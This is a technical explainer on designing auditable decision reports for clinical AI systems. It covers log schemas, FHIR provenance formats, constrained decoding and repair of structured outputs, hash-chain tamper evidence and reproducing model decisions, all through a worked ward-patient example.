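- evidence items, here the hospital's own procedure and an outside source on which facilities accept complex infusions, each with its version and a grade for its strength
- the policies applied, each with a version, a pass or fail and a coded reason
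- two rejected facilities, one because nobody had verified what care it could provide and the other because it was outside the insurer's network
- the risk tier, which here requires human confirmation, and a case manager's sign-off, still pending

The verdict is "revise", with an instruction to attach the form.

Some of these entries would have helped with the ward patient. If the hospital had a rule that a lactate result may be no more than six hours old, the record would contain a "fail" and the version of the rule that produced it. A required sign-off stays visible as "pending" until somebody gives it. In MedLog, by contrast, an empty feedback field could mean that the doctor ignored the advice or had nothing to add.

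The rejected alternatives need more caution. Wu and colleagues include them so that auditors can reconstruct why the system chose one option over another, yet the example record doesn't show what produced them. Software can look up whether a facility is in an insurer's network, but if a language model lists the diagnoses it "considered" for the ward patient, an auditor can't assume that the model weighed any of them.

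Wu and colleagues have run ClinGuard only on synthetic and retrospective data. No proposal reached approval in their bench tests, partly because the stored records lacked forms and insurance details that the rules required. The tests therefore could not show how well ClinGuard's record captures an action that goes ahead.

### Fitting the fields into existing formats

A decision report is more useful if other software can read it, and hospitals already exchange data in standard formats. The most important of these is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard from the organisation HL7. FHIR divides a patient's record into resources, small structured documents that each describe one thing. A lactate result, for example, is an Observation resource.

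| Format | What it is | Report fields it can hold | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIR Provenance | A resource that describes who or what produced other data, when and from which sources | Model, user, inputs, outputs | Whether anybody read the output |
| FHIR AuditEvent | A resource that describes an event in a computer system and who took part | Header, user, target | Usually the text of the advice |
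| FHIR GuidanceResponse | A resource for a decision support service's reply to a request | Header, target, outputs | Most input values, and what the clinician did |
| CDS Hooks | A protocol by which a record system calls a decision support service at a set moment, such as when a doctor opens a chart, and displays the reply as a "card" | Inputs, outputs, feedback | Any duty to store the messages |
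| DICOM structured report | A document of coded findings linked to medical images | Model, target, images used, outputs, name of the person who verified them | Prompts, and most of what happens outside imaging |
| W3C PROV | A general vocabulary for the history of data, from the World Wide Web Consortium | Links between any of the fields | Medical content |

PROV describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. In Noori and colleagues' mapping, the MedLog record is an entity, the call to the model is an activity, and the model and user are agents. With PROV's "used" relation, the ward software could also state that the call used the lactate result. This would mean only that the software gave the result to the model, so an auditor could not conclude from it that the lactate affected the advice.

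A service can return a GuidanceResponse with the status "data-required" when it needs more information before it can finish. The ward system could have used this status to request a new lactate measurement instead of assessing the patient with an old one, but a developer would have to program it to check the age of the result first.

CDS Hooks comes closest to covering the doctor's part. The record system can send back a message when the user accepts or overrides a card, and for an override the message can include a coded reason and a comment. These messages are optional, and a card that nobody acts on may produce none.

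A DICOM structured report from an AI tool that reads chest X-rays could link a suspected nodule to the exact image, give the algorithm's name and version, and show whether a named person had verified the finding. The format would be a poor fit for the ward system because it has no image to link to.

Oke warns that combining several of these formats does not make the whole chain consistent. Every component might keep a valid record while the screen shows the advice beside the wrong hospital stay. The standards also differ in maturity. PROV's data model is a finished recommendation, but Provenance and AuditEvent still have trial-use status in FHIR R4, the release Oke's example is based on.

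### Marking data that came from AI

A doctor who opens the chart a week later just wants to know whether AI wrote any of it. HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to mark resources that an AI system has produced or altered. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025) announced that the guide would soon go to a vote, with a testing session for software makers in January 2026. By late July 2026 the working copy had reached version 1.0.0, but HL7 still labelled it "not an authorized publication".

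The guide has a tag that goes on the resource itself to show that AI was involved. Software that finds the tag can look for a Provenance resource with the details. *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025) describes three ways to get the Provenance resource: by a separate search, by a query that returns both resources together, or by storing it inside the resource it describes. An early draft from HL7 lists templates for the AI software, its data, its provenance and its model card. The guide uses a model card designed by the Coalition for Health AI, as CHAI (2026) announced.

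All this concerns health data that AI produced or changed. If the doctor reads the ward system's paragraph and closes the window, the chart may have no new entry to tag. If the hospital saves the paragraph as a note, the tag shows the next reader that AI was involved, but not that software copied the 2.8 from the laboratory system while the model wrote the word "recent". PROV could record that difference by treating each field as a separate entity with its own author, but none of these formats requires this.

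### A complete report for the ward patient

The example below follows MedLog's nine fields and adds ClinGuard's context hash, a state for each clinical input, and a label that marks each entry as system-recorded, model-stated or human-entered. The labels appear here as comments for readability, but JSON does not allow comments, so working software would store them as data.

```
{
  "header": {
    "event_id": "ward-8841",                       // system
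    "schema_version": "1.0",                       // system
    "inputs_read_at": "2026-03-12T14:02:05Z",      // system
    "model_called_at": "2026-03-12T14:02:07Z",     // system
    "run_status": "completed"                      // system
  },
  "model": {
    "name": "ward-risk-assistant",                 // system
    "version": "4.2.1",                            // system
    "prompt_version": "risk-07",                   // system
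    "temperature": 0.7                             // system
  },
  "user": {
    "calling_process": "ward-risk-service",        // system
    "reader_account": "dr-0312"                    // system
  },
  "target": {
    "patient_id": "p-20597"                        // system
  },
  "inputs": {
    "context_hash": "sha256:7be1...c40d",          // system
    "lactate": {
      "state": "measured",                         // system
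      "value": 2.8,                                // system
      "unit": "mmol/L",                            // system
      "collected_at": "2026-03-12T05:02:00Z",      // system
      "source": "Observation/55310/_history/2"     // system
    },
    "temperature": {
      "state": "measured",                         // system
      "value": 38.6,                               // system
      "unit": "Cel",                               // system
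      "collected_at": "2026-03-12T13:40:00Z"       // system
    },
    "blood_pressure": {
      "state": "measured",                         // system
      "value": "94/58",                            // system
      "unit": "mmHg",                              // system
      "collected_at": "2026-03-12T13:40:00Z"       // system
    },
    "creatinine": {
      "state": "measured",                         // system
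      "value": 78,                                 // system
      "unit": "umol/L",                            // system
      "lab_flag": "normal",                        // system
      "collected_at": "2026-03-12T05:02:00Z"       // system
    },
    "white_cell_count": {
      "state": "not_measured"                      // system
    },
    "urine_output": {
      "state": "partly_recorded",                  // system
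      "value": 200,                                // system
      "unit": "mL",                                // system
      "hours_recorded": 4,                         // system
      "hours_expected": 12                         // system
    }
  },
  "artifacts": {
    "state": "not_captured"                        // system
  },
  "outputs": {
    "risk": "low",                                 // model
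    "reason": "recent lactate is only mildly raised", // model
    "stated_confidence": 0.9,                      // model
    "full_text": "Febrile at 38.6. Recent lactate is only mildly raised. Low risk.",  // model
    "shown_at": "2026-03-12T14:03:01Z"             // system
  },
  "outcomes": {
    "state": "not_yet_linked"                      // system
  },
  "feedback": {
    "response": "accepted",                        // human
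    "comment_state": "left_blank",                 // system
    "responded_at": "2026-03-12T14:05:31Z"         // system
  }
}
```

The paragraph the doctor read contains no sampling time. In the report, an auditor can compare the lactate's `collected_at` time, 05:02, with the time of the call, 14:02, and see that the "recent" sample was nine hours old.

The auditor has to use the right timestamp, though. A laboratory result has three: when someone drew the blood, when the laboratory released the result, and when the AI system's software read it. If the report recorded only the last, the lactate would look two seconds old. FHIR's Observation resource has separate fields for the first two. MedLog's header records when the software retrieved the inputs, but the protocol does not specify a sampling time for each input, so a record could comply with MedLog without showing how old each result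 was. In Bern, Noori and colleagues worked out the age of each laboratory result afterwards.

A system-recorded entry can also be wrong at its source. If a nurse mistyped the blood pressure in the chart, the report will reproduce the mistake.

### Missing, normal and partial data

Every clinical input in the example has a state because a blank can mean several things. Nobody measured the patient's white cell count, while the creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, came back normal. If the software passed on only abnormal results, both tests would be absent from the report, and an auditor could not tell whether the model had a normal result or no result.

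A partial record can mislead in the other direction. The chart shows 200 mL of urine, but staff recorded it for only four of the last twelve hours. That is 50 mL an hour over four hours, which is unremarkable for most adults, but only about 17 mL an hour over twelve. For a 70 kg patient, doctors usually start to worry below about 35 mL an hour. The total alone would not be enough for the model or the auditor to determine which rate is correct.

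FHIR has codes for why a value is absent. They distinguish a test that nobody performed from one whose result is temporarily unavailable, which matters if a fresh lactate sample is already in the laboratory. The list has no code for "partly recorded", since a partly recorded value is not absent, so the hospital itself would have to add the hours of coverage.

ClinGuard contains a rule that shows how easily these states merge. In the version that Wu and colleagues print, a patient's circulation counts as unstable if any of three things is true:

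- the mean arterial pressure has been below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes
- the patient is receiving drugs to raise the blood pressure
- the latest lactate is 4 mmol/L or more

If the pressure is missing and there are no data on those drugs, the result is "unknown" and the case goes to a senior doctor. This precaution is sensible, but the rule has no equivalent for a missing lactate and does not limit how old a lactate result can be. As written, a patient with an adequate blood pressure and no lactate measurement gets the same answer as one whose lactate is normal. The rule would also accept a single pressure reading, which cannot show what happened over 15 minutes.

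### What the choices cost

The report can copy each input or point to where it is stored. Copying a lactate value takes almost no space and preserves what the software gave the model, but copying the whole chart creates a second store of private data that the hospital has to protect. Pointers avoid this, and for scans or genetic data they may be the only practical option. Noori and colleagues note that pointers can also keep the log outside the legal medical record, because the advice itself stays in the patient's chart.

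A pointer is only useful while it leads to the same data. In Bern, the MedLog records pointed to cells in a database. The hospital had replaced its data system in 2024 and had to remap the model's inputs, and a second migration could break the old pointers. Some pointers in Wu and colleagues' example record are search queries, including one that retrieves the patient's latest creatinine. If the ward report stored such a query for lactate, an auditor who ran it the next morning might get a new result and never see the 2.8. The context hash would show that the data no longer matched, but the auditor could not recover the missing number from it. A reasonable compromise is to copy short values into the report with their times, and to point to a fixed version of anything large.

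There is a similar trade-off between coded values and free text. If doctors choose a reason for an override from a list, a program can count how often they chose "input out of date". In free text, they might write "old lactate", "bloods from this morning" or "needs repeat gas", and somebody has to work out that these mean the same thing. In the Ho Chi Minh City deployment, Noori and colleagues had to sort clinicians' feedback into four categories before analysing it.

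A fixed list, however, can contain only problems that its designers thought of, and a busy doctor may pick the first entry just to close the window. Noori and colleagues also warn that once a hospital derives performance measures from a log, people may start to work towards the measures instead of better care. A short list with an optional comment is probably best for override reasons, if the report records the list's version. Without the version, an auditor could mistake a renamed code for a sudden fall in "input out of date" overrides.

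The last choice is how much of the model's working to keep. A compact record omits the artifacts field, as in the example. A full trace might add everything the software retrieved from the chart, every intermediate call and the model's reasoning text. This gives an investigator much more evidence, especially when one question to an AI agent sets off dozens of calls. It also takes more space. Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could produce gigabytes to terabytes a day in one hospital. Detailed traces could also help an attacker copy a supplier's model or discover what data it was trained on, so suppliers may resist sharing them.

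Hospitals can save space by keeping full traces for only some calls, but the selection rule can exclude important failures. A rule that keeps traces only for patients the model rates as high risk would leave none for the ward patient, whom the model rated low risk. Noori and colleagues point out that such rules favour cases already recognised as unusual and can miss failures that develop slowly. A random sample of all calls would include some patients wrongly rated low risk, but a sample of one call in a hundred would most likely miss this one. Keeping every trace for a few weeks would give staff time to save the ones that turn out to matter, but the hospital would have to store many traces that nobody will ever read.

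## Getting a language model to fill the fields correctly

In the example report for the ward patient, the model writes only four entries: the risk level, the reason, the confidence figure and the full text. They must be structured output, meaning output that follows the schema, so that the software can file them in the right fields. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt, block every token that would break it, or check the finished output and have the model repair it. Many systems combine these methods.

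### Asking for the format

The simplest method is to put the schema in the prompt, perhaps with an example or two, and ask for only JSON. This makes the right format more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model still generates text in the usual way. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tried this on doctors' notes. Some models wrapped the JSON in a formatting tag, some added remarks around it, and one left out commas. Any of these can stop a program from reading the output. One model added the tag only occasionally, so a short test may not reveal the fault.

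Newer models can do much better. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.97% of text tasks, and the median across 21 models was 97.5%. At the median rate, a ward system making 1,000 calls a day would still produce about 25 unusable outputs.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding blocks format errors while the model is writing. At each step, software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero (masking) and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1 (renormalising). If V is the set of tokens that the schema allows at that point, the new probability of an allowed token t is:

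$$P_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{P(t)}{\sum_{u \in V} P(u)}$$

Suppose the schema allows only "low", "moderate" or "high" as a risk level, and the right value for a patient is "high". The model gives "high" a probability of 60% and "low" 20%. The remaining 20% goes to tokens the schema forbids, such as the start of a chatty sentence. Blocking those tokens leaves 80%, so "high" rises to 60/80, or 75%, and "low" to 20/80, or 25%.

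Blocking makes the right answer more likely, but it also makes a wrong answer in the right format more likely. Without blocking, 20 outputs in 100 would have been visibly broken and another 20 would have been wrong but well formed. With blocking, none are broken and 25 are wrong but well formed. A hospital that counts only broken outputs would see the problem disappear, even though some of those outputs have been replaced by errors that are harder to notice.

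When an answer takes several tokens, constrained decoding can change the relative odds of the valid answers, because the software blocks invalid tokens one at a time without looking ahead. Suppose the schema allows "low risk" and "high risk", and the model without constraints would write "low risk" 40% of the time, "high risk" 20% and "high concern" 40%. If the software discarded each invalid answer and tried again, the result would be "low risk" two times in three. With constrained decoding, the model starts with "high" 60% of the time, and the software then allows only "risk", so the result is "high risk" 60% of the time. Two systems with the same model and prompt could therefore tend towards opposite advice. The decision report should include a system-recorded field for the method used.

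Constrained decoding also has practical limits. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that each supports only part of the JSON Schema language. None of the outputs for a 369-field schema for company filings was valid. A hospital with a large schema may have to split it or leave some rules to a later check.

### Checking and repairing

The third method lets the model finish and then runs a validator, a program that compares the output with the schema. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested it on 320 written clinical scenarios with three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The procedure had four steps:

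1. The model receives the scenario, the schema and two example outputs, and writes its answer.
2. The validator checks that each required field is present, has the right type, and respects any list of permitted values, pattern or numerical range.
3. If it finds errors, software sends the model a new prompt with the scenario, the faulty output, the list of errors and the schema.
4. The model writes a new version and the validator checks it again, with at most three repairs before the case counts as a failure.

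With the first prompt alone, 854 of 960 outputs followed the schema. The first repair attempt fixed another 77, the second fixed 19, and the third fixed none, bringing the total to 950.

Of the 106 faulty outputs, 54 contained a value outside a permitted list and 48 contained a code in the wrong format. For example, a model might write "BD" for a drug taken twice a day when the schema accepted only the American "BID", or "CPT_74140" for a procedure code that should have been "74140". A clinician would understand both, but a billing system might reject them.

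The validator checked only the form of a code, so a well-formed code that doesn't exist would pass. Shen also did not assess whether the diagnoses or treatments were right. The figure of 950 therefore means that a program could read 99% of the outputs, some of which could still contain dangerous advice.

The repair prompt included an instruction to preserve clinical accuracy, but the validator would not detect it if the model changed the dose while fixing "BD". If the hospital stores only the final version, an auditor cannot discover the change later, so the hospital should keep every attempt, along with the errors that prompted the next one.

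Software can make some corrections without the model. A fixed rule could replace "BD" with "BID" without changing the dose. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) describes a clean-up program that standardises values and drops any medical concept whose identifier isn't in the schema. Dropping a concept is riskier than replacing a value, because the output then looks as if the model had never mentioned the concept. The program should record what it removed.

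### The flag that must be true

Shen's schema contains a fault that a hospital should avoid copying. Its two safety flags, one for checking the patient's allergies and one for screening for drug interactions, can only be "true". If a model writes "false", the validator reports the same type of error as it does for "BD". The model then receives a repair prompt, and the obvious way to correct the error is to write "true".

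The procedure Shen describes runs neither check. The model receives a short description of a patient and returns text, so "true" is only an unverified statement that the check was made. "False" would often be more accurate, but the repair loop treats it as a mistake. Constrained decoding would be worse because, with "true" as the only permitted token, renormalising raises its probability to 100%, even if the model had given it 1%.

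An auditor who later searched for prescriptions without an allergy check would find none. The hospital might cite that result as evidence of safe practice.

The remedy is to take the field away from the model. Suppose the ward system also suggested an antibiotic. Separate software would compare the drug with the allergy list in the chart, and would write something like this:

```
"allergy_check": {
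  "state": "completed",                          // system
  "result": "no_match",                          // system
  "checker_version": "3.1",                      // system
  "allergy_list_read_at": "2026-03-12T14:02:06Z" // system
}
```

The schema has to allow the state "not_run" for cases where the check didn't run. The hospital can still require the check by having the software withhold the suggestion until the state is "completed". A state of "completed" shows that a program compared the drug with the list, but the list may be incomplete, since a patient may never have told anyone about a reaction to penicillin.

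### Does structure make the answers worse?

Requiring a model to fill in structured fields may limit its ability to reason through the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues in which strict formats reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 10–30%. Researchers have since disagreed about how general the loss is and what causes it.

Requesting a format and blocking tokens are both possible causes. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two by comparing models' answers to the same questions with no format, with a requested format, and with a format both requested and enforced. The tests used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on problems in maths, science and logic. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of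 those the effect was present when the format was only requested. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for structured output.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached almost the opposite conclusion after testing three open-weight models on 200 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Loss from enforcing (points) |
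|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 | 25.3 |

Asking for JSON helped two of the models, but enforcing it lowered the scores of all three, although Verma warns that the middle result is noisy. The experiment also shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. In a first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% with no format because its long reasoning hit the output limit before it reached an answer. Verma found the figure implausible, turned off the long reasoning and started again.

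*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that blocking tokens does no harm if the prompt and expected format are the same with and without blocking. It supports this with experiments and a proof. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Constrained decoding divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens at that step. That total is never more than 1, so the probability of the right answer can't fall.

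The proof assumes that the model's reasoning is fixed and that the schema allows the right answer. It covers only the final answer, and it counts an answer as wrong if software can't extract it, even if a person reading the output would have accepted it.

When the reasoning is held fixed, the experiments agree with the proof. On a puzzle where the model must give the last letters of four names, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.1% when the researchers constrained the final answer. But they had told the software that the answer was exactly four letters long, which rules out many mistakes, and such specific information is rarely available for clinical questions.

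The proof assumes the reasoning is fixed, which may explain how Verma could find a 25-point loss without contradicting it. If software enforces JSON from the first token, the model may write less of its reasoning, or write it differently, and so reach a different answer. Verma didn't test this explanation. None of these three studies used clinical tasks, so a hospital can't tell from them how much its own system would lose.

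A medical test suggests that enforcing an output format often reduces accuracy only slightly, but can make a model that reasons before answering fail. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on finding and labeling terms such as drugs and symptoms in Japanese case reports. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses terms or reports wrong ones. Enforcing JSON changed the scores of seven models by between −0.014 and +0.008. But LLM-jp-4-32B, which normally writes out its reasoning first, fell from 0.150 to zero when the format applied to everything it wrote. It scored 0.172 when only its answer was constrained, though it also had extra room to write. Without training for the task, the best model scored only 0.337, and enforcing the format didn't help it.

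It seems safest to have the model reason first and format its answer afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had models answer in plain text and then convert the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and got worse in two. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) tested a similar method on school maths problems, in which the model wrote an unconstrained draft and then a constrained version. For a very small model, the share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0%.

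The second call roughly doubles the amount of text the model has to generate. It can also drop information from the draft. If the draft reads "low risk, provided that a repeat lactate is normal" and the schema has no place for conditions, the report will list only "low". The hospital should store the draft and link it to the final version so that an auditor can compare them.

Whichever method it chooses, the hospital has to make sure that the schema allows the right answer. Shen's schema allowed only five dose units (mg, ml, g, mcg and units). One output that the models never repaired used "mg/kg/hour", a normal way to express an infusion rate. Constrained decoding would have forced the model to choose one of the five, and "mg" alone describes a different dose.

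The ward patient's risk field has the same weakness if it permits only "low", "moderate" and "high". When the lactate result is nine hours old, the best answer might be that the risk can't be assessed without a new sample. Adding "cannot_assess" makes that answer possible, although some models may rarely choose it. Verma gave models requests that none of the available software functions could handle, so the right response was to call none. Qwen3-8B called no function in 91.5% of cases, but Mistral-7B did so in only 46%.

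### Where to put the reason

A language model generates each token using only the text before it. In the ward patient's report, the risk comes before the reason. If the model generated them in that order, it wrote "low" before the sentence about the lactate, so that sentence can't have shaped the answer.

If the schema puts the reason first, the model has the sentence about the lactate in its context when it generates the risk level. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) uses this order for its clinical classification tasks, with up to 600 characters of reasoning followed by a label from a fixed list. The reason can then influence the label, but checking whether it did requires a separate test of faithfulness.

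The fields in the stored report may not be in the order the model generated them. Programs that read and write JSON can rearrange fields, and a database may sort them alphabetically. The model may also have written a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text produced before the answer, so a reason placed last in the report could repeat one the model wrote first. To work out which parts of the output could have influenced others, an auditor needs the model's raw output, including any reasoning text the supplier makes available. The example report marks its artifacts as "not_captured", so its auditor couldn't do this.

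### Valid but wrong

Output can be valid far more often than it is correct. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) asked four models to convert 300 invented restaurant orders into JSON, using a small fixed menu so that software could check every detail. When the provider enforced the schema, all four models always produced valid output, but the share of fully correct orders ranged from 2.0% for the weakest model to 81.3% for the strongest.

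Li's scoring was so strict that leaving out a default size counted as a failure. Li separately counted orders that the system should never have accepted, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. The weakest model unsafely accepted 41.7% of all its cases, and the strongest accepted none. Enforcing the schema reduced unsafe acceptances in two of the models, by 3.3 and 5.0 percentage points. These rates don't carry over to a hospital, because the task was ordering food from a seven-item menu, but a prescribing system could make the same kind of allergy mistake in correctly formatted JSON.

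*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a clinical version of this task, filling in 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The prompt included the schema, and a rule-based check was run on the output. The best model got 86.0% of fields right, compared with 98.4% for a research assistant working by hand. On a few reports, the model's accuracy fell below 65%.

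The best model was right on 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers, but on only 77.3% of fields with a fixed list of categories. It had trouble with negation, as in "no nodule seen", and with matching a doctor's wording to the right category. (These figures must be counted differently from the overall 86.0%, because 157 of the fields were categorical and 77.3% accuracy on those would limit the total to about 81%.) The human's mistakes were mostly clerical, such as failing to split a nodule's three dimensions across three fields. A validator can catch many errors of that sort, but not "present" in a field where the doctor reported "absent", because both are permitted values.

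Combining the methods still leaves errors in the content of the fields. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) used constrained decoding and then repair to turn clinical notes into FHIR resources. In the 20 notes the researchers checked themselves, only three errors violated the schema. The model also missed 17 items, chose 12 wrong codes, stated eight wrong relations between items and invented two.

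Missing items are especially hard to notice when the model reaches its token limit. Han and colleagues first limited each answer to 900 tokens, and the answers for about a fifth of the sentences hit the limit. Those sentences contained roughly half of all the terms the models were supposed to find. Where it could, the researchers' software kept the complete entries and closed the unfinished list, which produced valid JSON with the later entries missing. If the ward system did this with a list of abnormal results, the lactate might be missing, and the doctor would have no reason to suspect that the list had been cut short. The software that runs the model can record why each output stopped, and the token limit, alongside the answer.

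## Storing reports and reproducing a decision

Suppose an auditor reviews the advice on the ward patient a year later. The stored report gives the time of the blood sample as 05:02, nine hours before the advice. If somebody at the hospital had since changed this to 13:02, the report would look normal and the advice would be easier to defend. The auditor therefore needs tamper-evident storage, which reveals later changes even if it can't prevent them. An auditor who trusts the record may also want to know whether the same input would produce the same advice again, but many reports don't contain the information needed to check this.

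### A chain of three records

A hash chain is a common way to make records tamper-evident. Any change to a record changes its hash, as with the context hash in the ward patient's report. Each record in the chain stores the previous record's hash, and software includes that value when calculating the record's own hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Contents | Hash of the previous record | Own hash |
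|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ward patient, lactate sampled at 05:02, risk "low" | 0000 | 4f2a |
| 2 | Second patient, risk "high" | 4f2a | 91c7 |
| 3 | Third patient, risk "moderate" | 91c7 | d05e |

If an insider changes 05:02 to 13:02, the hash of record 1 becomes, say, b83d, which no longer matches the 4f2a stored in record 2. The insider can write b83d into record 2, but this changes record 2's hash, which then no longer matches the value in record 3. The insider has to rewrite every later record to hide one edit.

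A decision report gets new entries after the advice appears. The doctor accepted the advice more than two minutes after seeing it, and the outcome may arrive weeks later. If the hospital seals the report as soon as the model answers, each legitimate addition will look like tampering. The hospital can avoid this by chaining the report's separate messages, so that the doctor's response becomes a new entry with the same identifier.

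ClinGuard, the software that checks an AI agent's proposed actions, keeps a chain of small entries, which Wu and colleagues call envelopes. Each envelope contains hashes of the patient data, the proposal, the result of the check and the action, along with a pointer to the full decision record. Adding an envelope took under 0.04 milliseconds whether the chain held 100 entries or 100,000, and verifying 100,000 took about two-thirds of a second. These figures come from one workstation, but they suggest that computing time isn't a good reason for a hospital to reject a hash chain.

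### Getting round the chain

The same speed helps a dishonest administrator. Anyone who can write to the whole chain can edit the first record and recalculate every later hash, presumably in about the time it takes to verify them. The chain will then be consistent even though its history is false.

A digital signature makes this harder. Software calculates the signature from the record and a secret key, and anybody can check it with the matching public key. An insider without the secret key can't sign the rebuilt records. ClinGuard signs each envelope when adding it to the chain. However, it keeps the signing keys and the ledger in the same tier, so an administrator with full control of that tier might be able to rebuild the chain and sign it again.

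Wu and colleagues claim only that their ledger is tamper-evident, not that it is absolutely immutable. They acknowledge that recalculating the hashes can't by itself stop a privileged insider from cutting off the end of the chain, or from replacing both the record and the software that verifies it. Cutting off the end is particularly easy because the remaining records still form a valid chain. For example, if somebody deletes records 2 and 3 of a three-record chain, record 1 is still valid.

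ClinGuard therefore requires the hospital to publish the latest hash periodically to an outside witness, which sees no patient data. It also requires write-once storage for the entries and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. In the example, a witness that holds d05e would expose a chain that now ends at 4f2a, or one that somebody had rebuilt with new hashes.

This protection starts only when the hospital publishes the hash. If it publishes at midnight, an insider has about ten hours to alter the report on advice given at 14:02. The auditor should also get the hash directly from the witness and check the chain with independent software, because an insider may have replaced the hospital's software.

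None of these measures ensures that an entry is correct, so the chain will preserve a mistyped blood pressure. The hospital should correct the error by adding a new entry, so that the auditor can see both the number the model received and the correct one.

A hash chain also can't show events that nobody logged. If the ward software gives advice without writing a record, the next record links to the last one that exists, and every hash still matches. Noori and colleagues point out that MedLog would miss consumer chatbots that staff use on their own devices. For approved systems, an auditor could compare the number of records with a count from another source, such as the supplier's bill for model calls.

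ClinGuard authorises no action if it can't write to the ledger. This prevents it from authorising unrecorded actions, but a ledger outage then holds up patients' referrals. Noori and colleagues recommend instead that writing a record in MedLog should never delay the model or an alert. They are surely right for an intensive care alarm, since a missing record does less harm than a missing alarm, but a referral to a nursing facility can usually wait until the ledger is working again.

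### Recalculating a result and re-running the model

A recalculation recomputes results from stored model outputs, while a re-run calls the model again on the stored input. Both can look like reproducing a decision, but a successful recalculation does not show what the model would do if called again.

A lung cancer study contains material for both. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested a system that sets out possible treatments and the conditions under which each would be suitable. Senior doctors wrote six rules for each of 40 cases, covering things like what information the decision depends on and which treatments deserve consideration. Three language models then rated treatment strategies against the rules, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each one. If rule *i* has weight *w* and rating *r*,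 the score for a strategy is:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose five of the rules for a case have a weight of 3 and received ratings of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, while the sixth has a weight of 2 and received a 1. The top of the fraction is 3 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 20 and the bottom is 2 × 17 = 34, so the score is 58.8. An auditor with the stored ratings will get 58.8 every time, and can catch a wrong weight or an arithmetic error. To find out whether the rating models would give the same ratings again, the auditor has to re-run them. It takes a separate test to find out whether the treatment system would write the same strategy again. When Wang and colleagues compared versions of the system with parts removed, they generated one report per case for each version, and they note that this design can't estimate how much the results vary from run to run.

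Hospitals can use recalculation to test their rules. Wu and colleagues suggest that a hospital adopting ClinGuard should store a set of proposals with the patient data and evidence behind each. The model writes the proposals once, and the software can then apply the rules to them as often as needed and get the same results. If the ward wanted to cut the age limit for lactate results from six hours to four, the software could apply the new limit to its stored reports and count how many more patients fail the rule, without running the model again.

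| What the auditor needs | For recalculation | For a re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Stored output | Yes | Yes, to compare with the new output |
| Rules, weights and thresholds, with their versions | Yes | Only if software applies them to the output |
| Exact build of the software that applies them | Yes | Only if software applies them to the output |
| Full prompt, as the model received it | No | Yes |
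| Documents the software retrieved | Only if a rule checks them | Yes |
| Temperature, token limit and any output constraints | No | Yes |
| Seed and state of the random number generator | Only if the calculation uses random numbers | Yes, if the model's output is random |
| Exact model version | No | Yes |
| Software and hardware that run the model | No | Yes, for an exact match |

A report should keep the documents themselves as well as the version of the knowledge base, because an auditor can't tell from the version alone which passages the model read. In the lung cancer study, the treatment system and a simpler reference tool used the same knowledge base, but Wang and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean they shared a search method, index, ranking or prompt. Two systems can therefore take different passages from the same knowledge base.

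Storing the seed may not be enough to reproduce a decision either. Wang and colleagues used the seed 42 to generate the first sets of cases for doctors to work on. They later added more sets, continuing from the existing counts, and could not recover the full state of the random number generator. They therefore don't describe the study as a fully reproducible randomised trial. This randomness affected which cases each doctor got, not what the model wrote, but a model server that draws random numbers for many users could have the same problem.

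The ward patient's report would support recalculation but not an exact re-run. It contains the model version, the prompt template version and the temperature (0.7), but omits the seed, the assembled prompt and any notes the software retrieved.

### Why a re-run can differ

At a temperature of zero, software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output. It often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change the total. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits has to add 1,000, −1,000 and 0.4. If it adds the first two numbers first, it gets 0 and then 0.4. If it adds the last two first, it gets −999.6, which it rounds to −1,000, and the total is 0.

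A model does billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together (batching). The effect is usually tiny. But if "low" and "moderate" are almost equally probable, it can change which word the model writes. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word, so a patient's advice could depend on how busy the server was.

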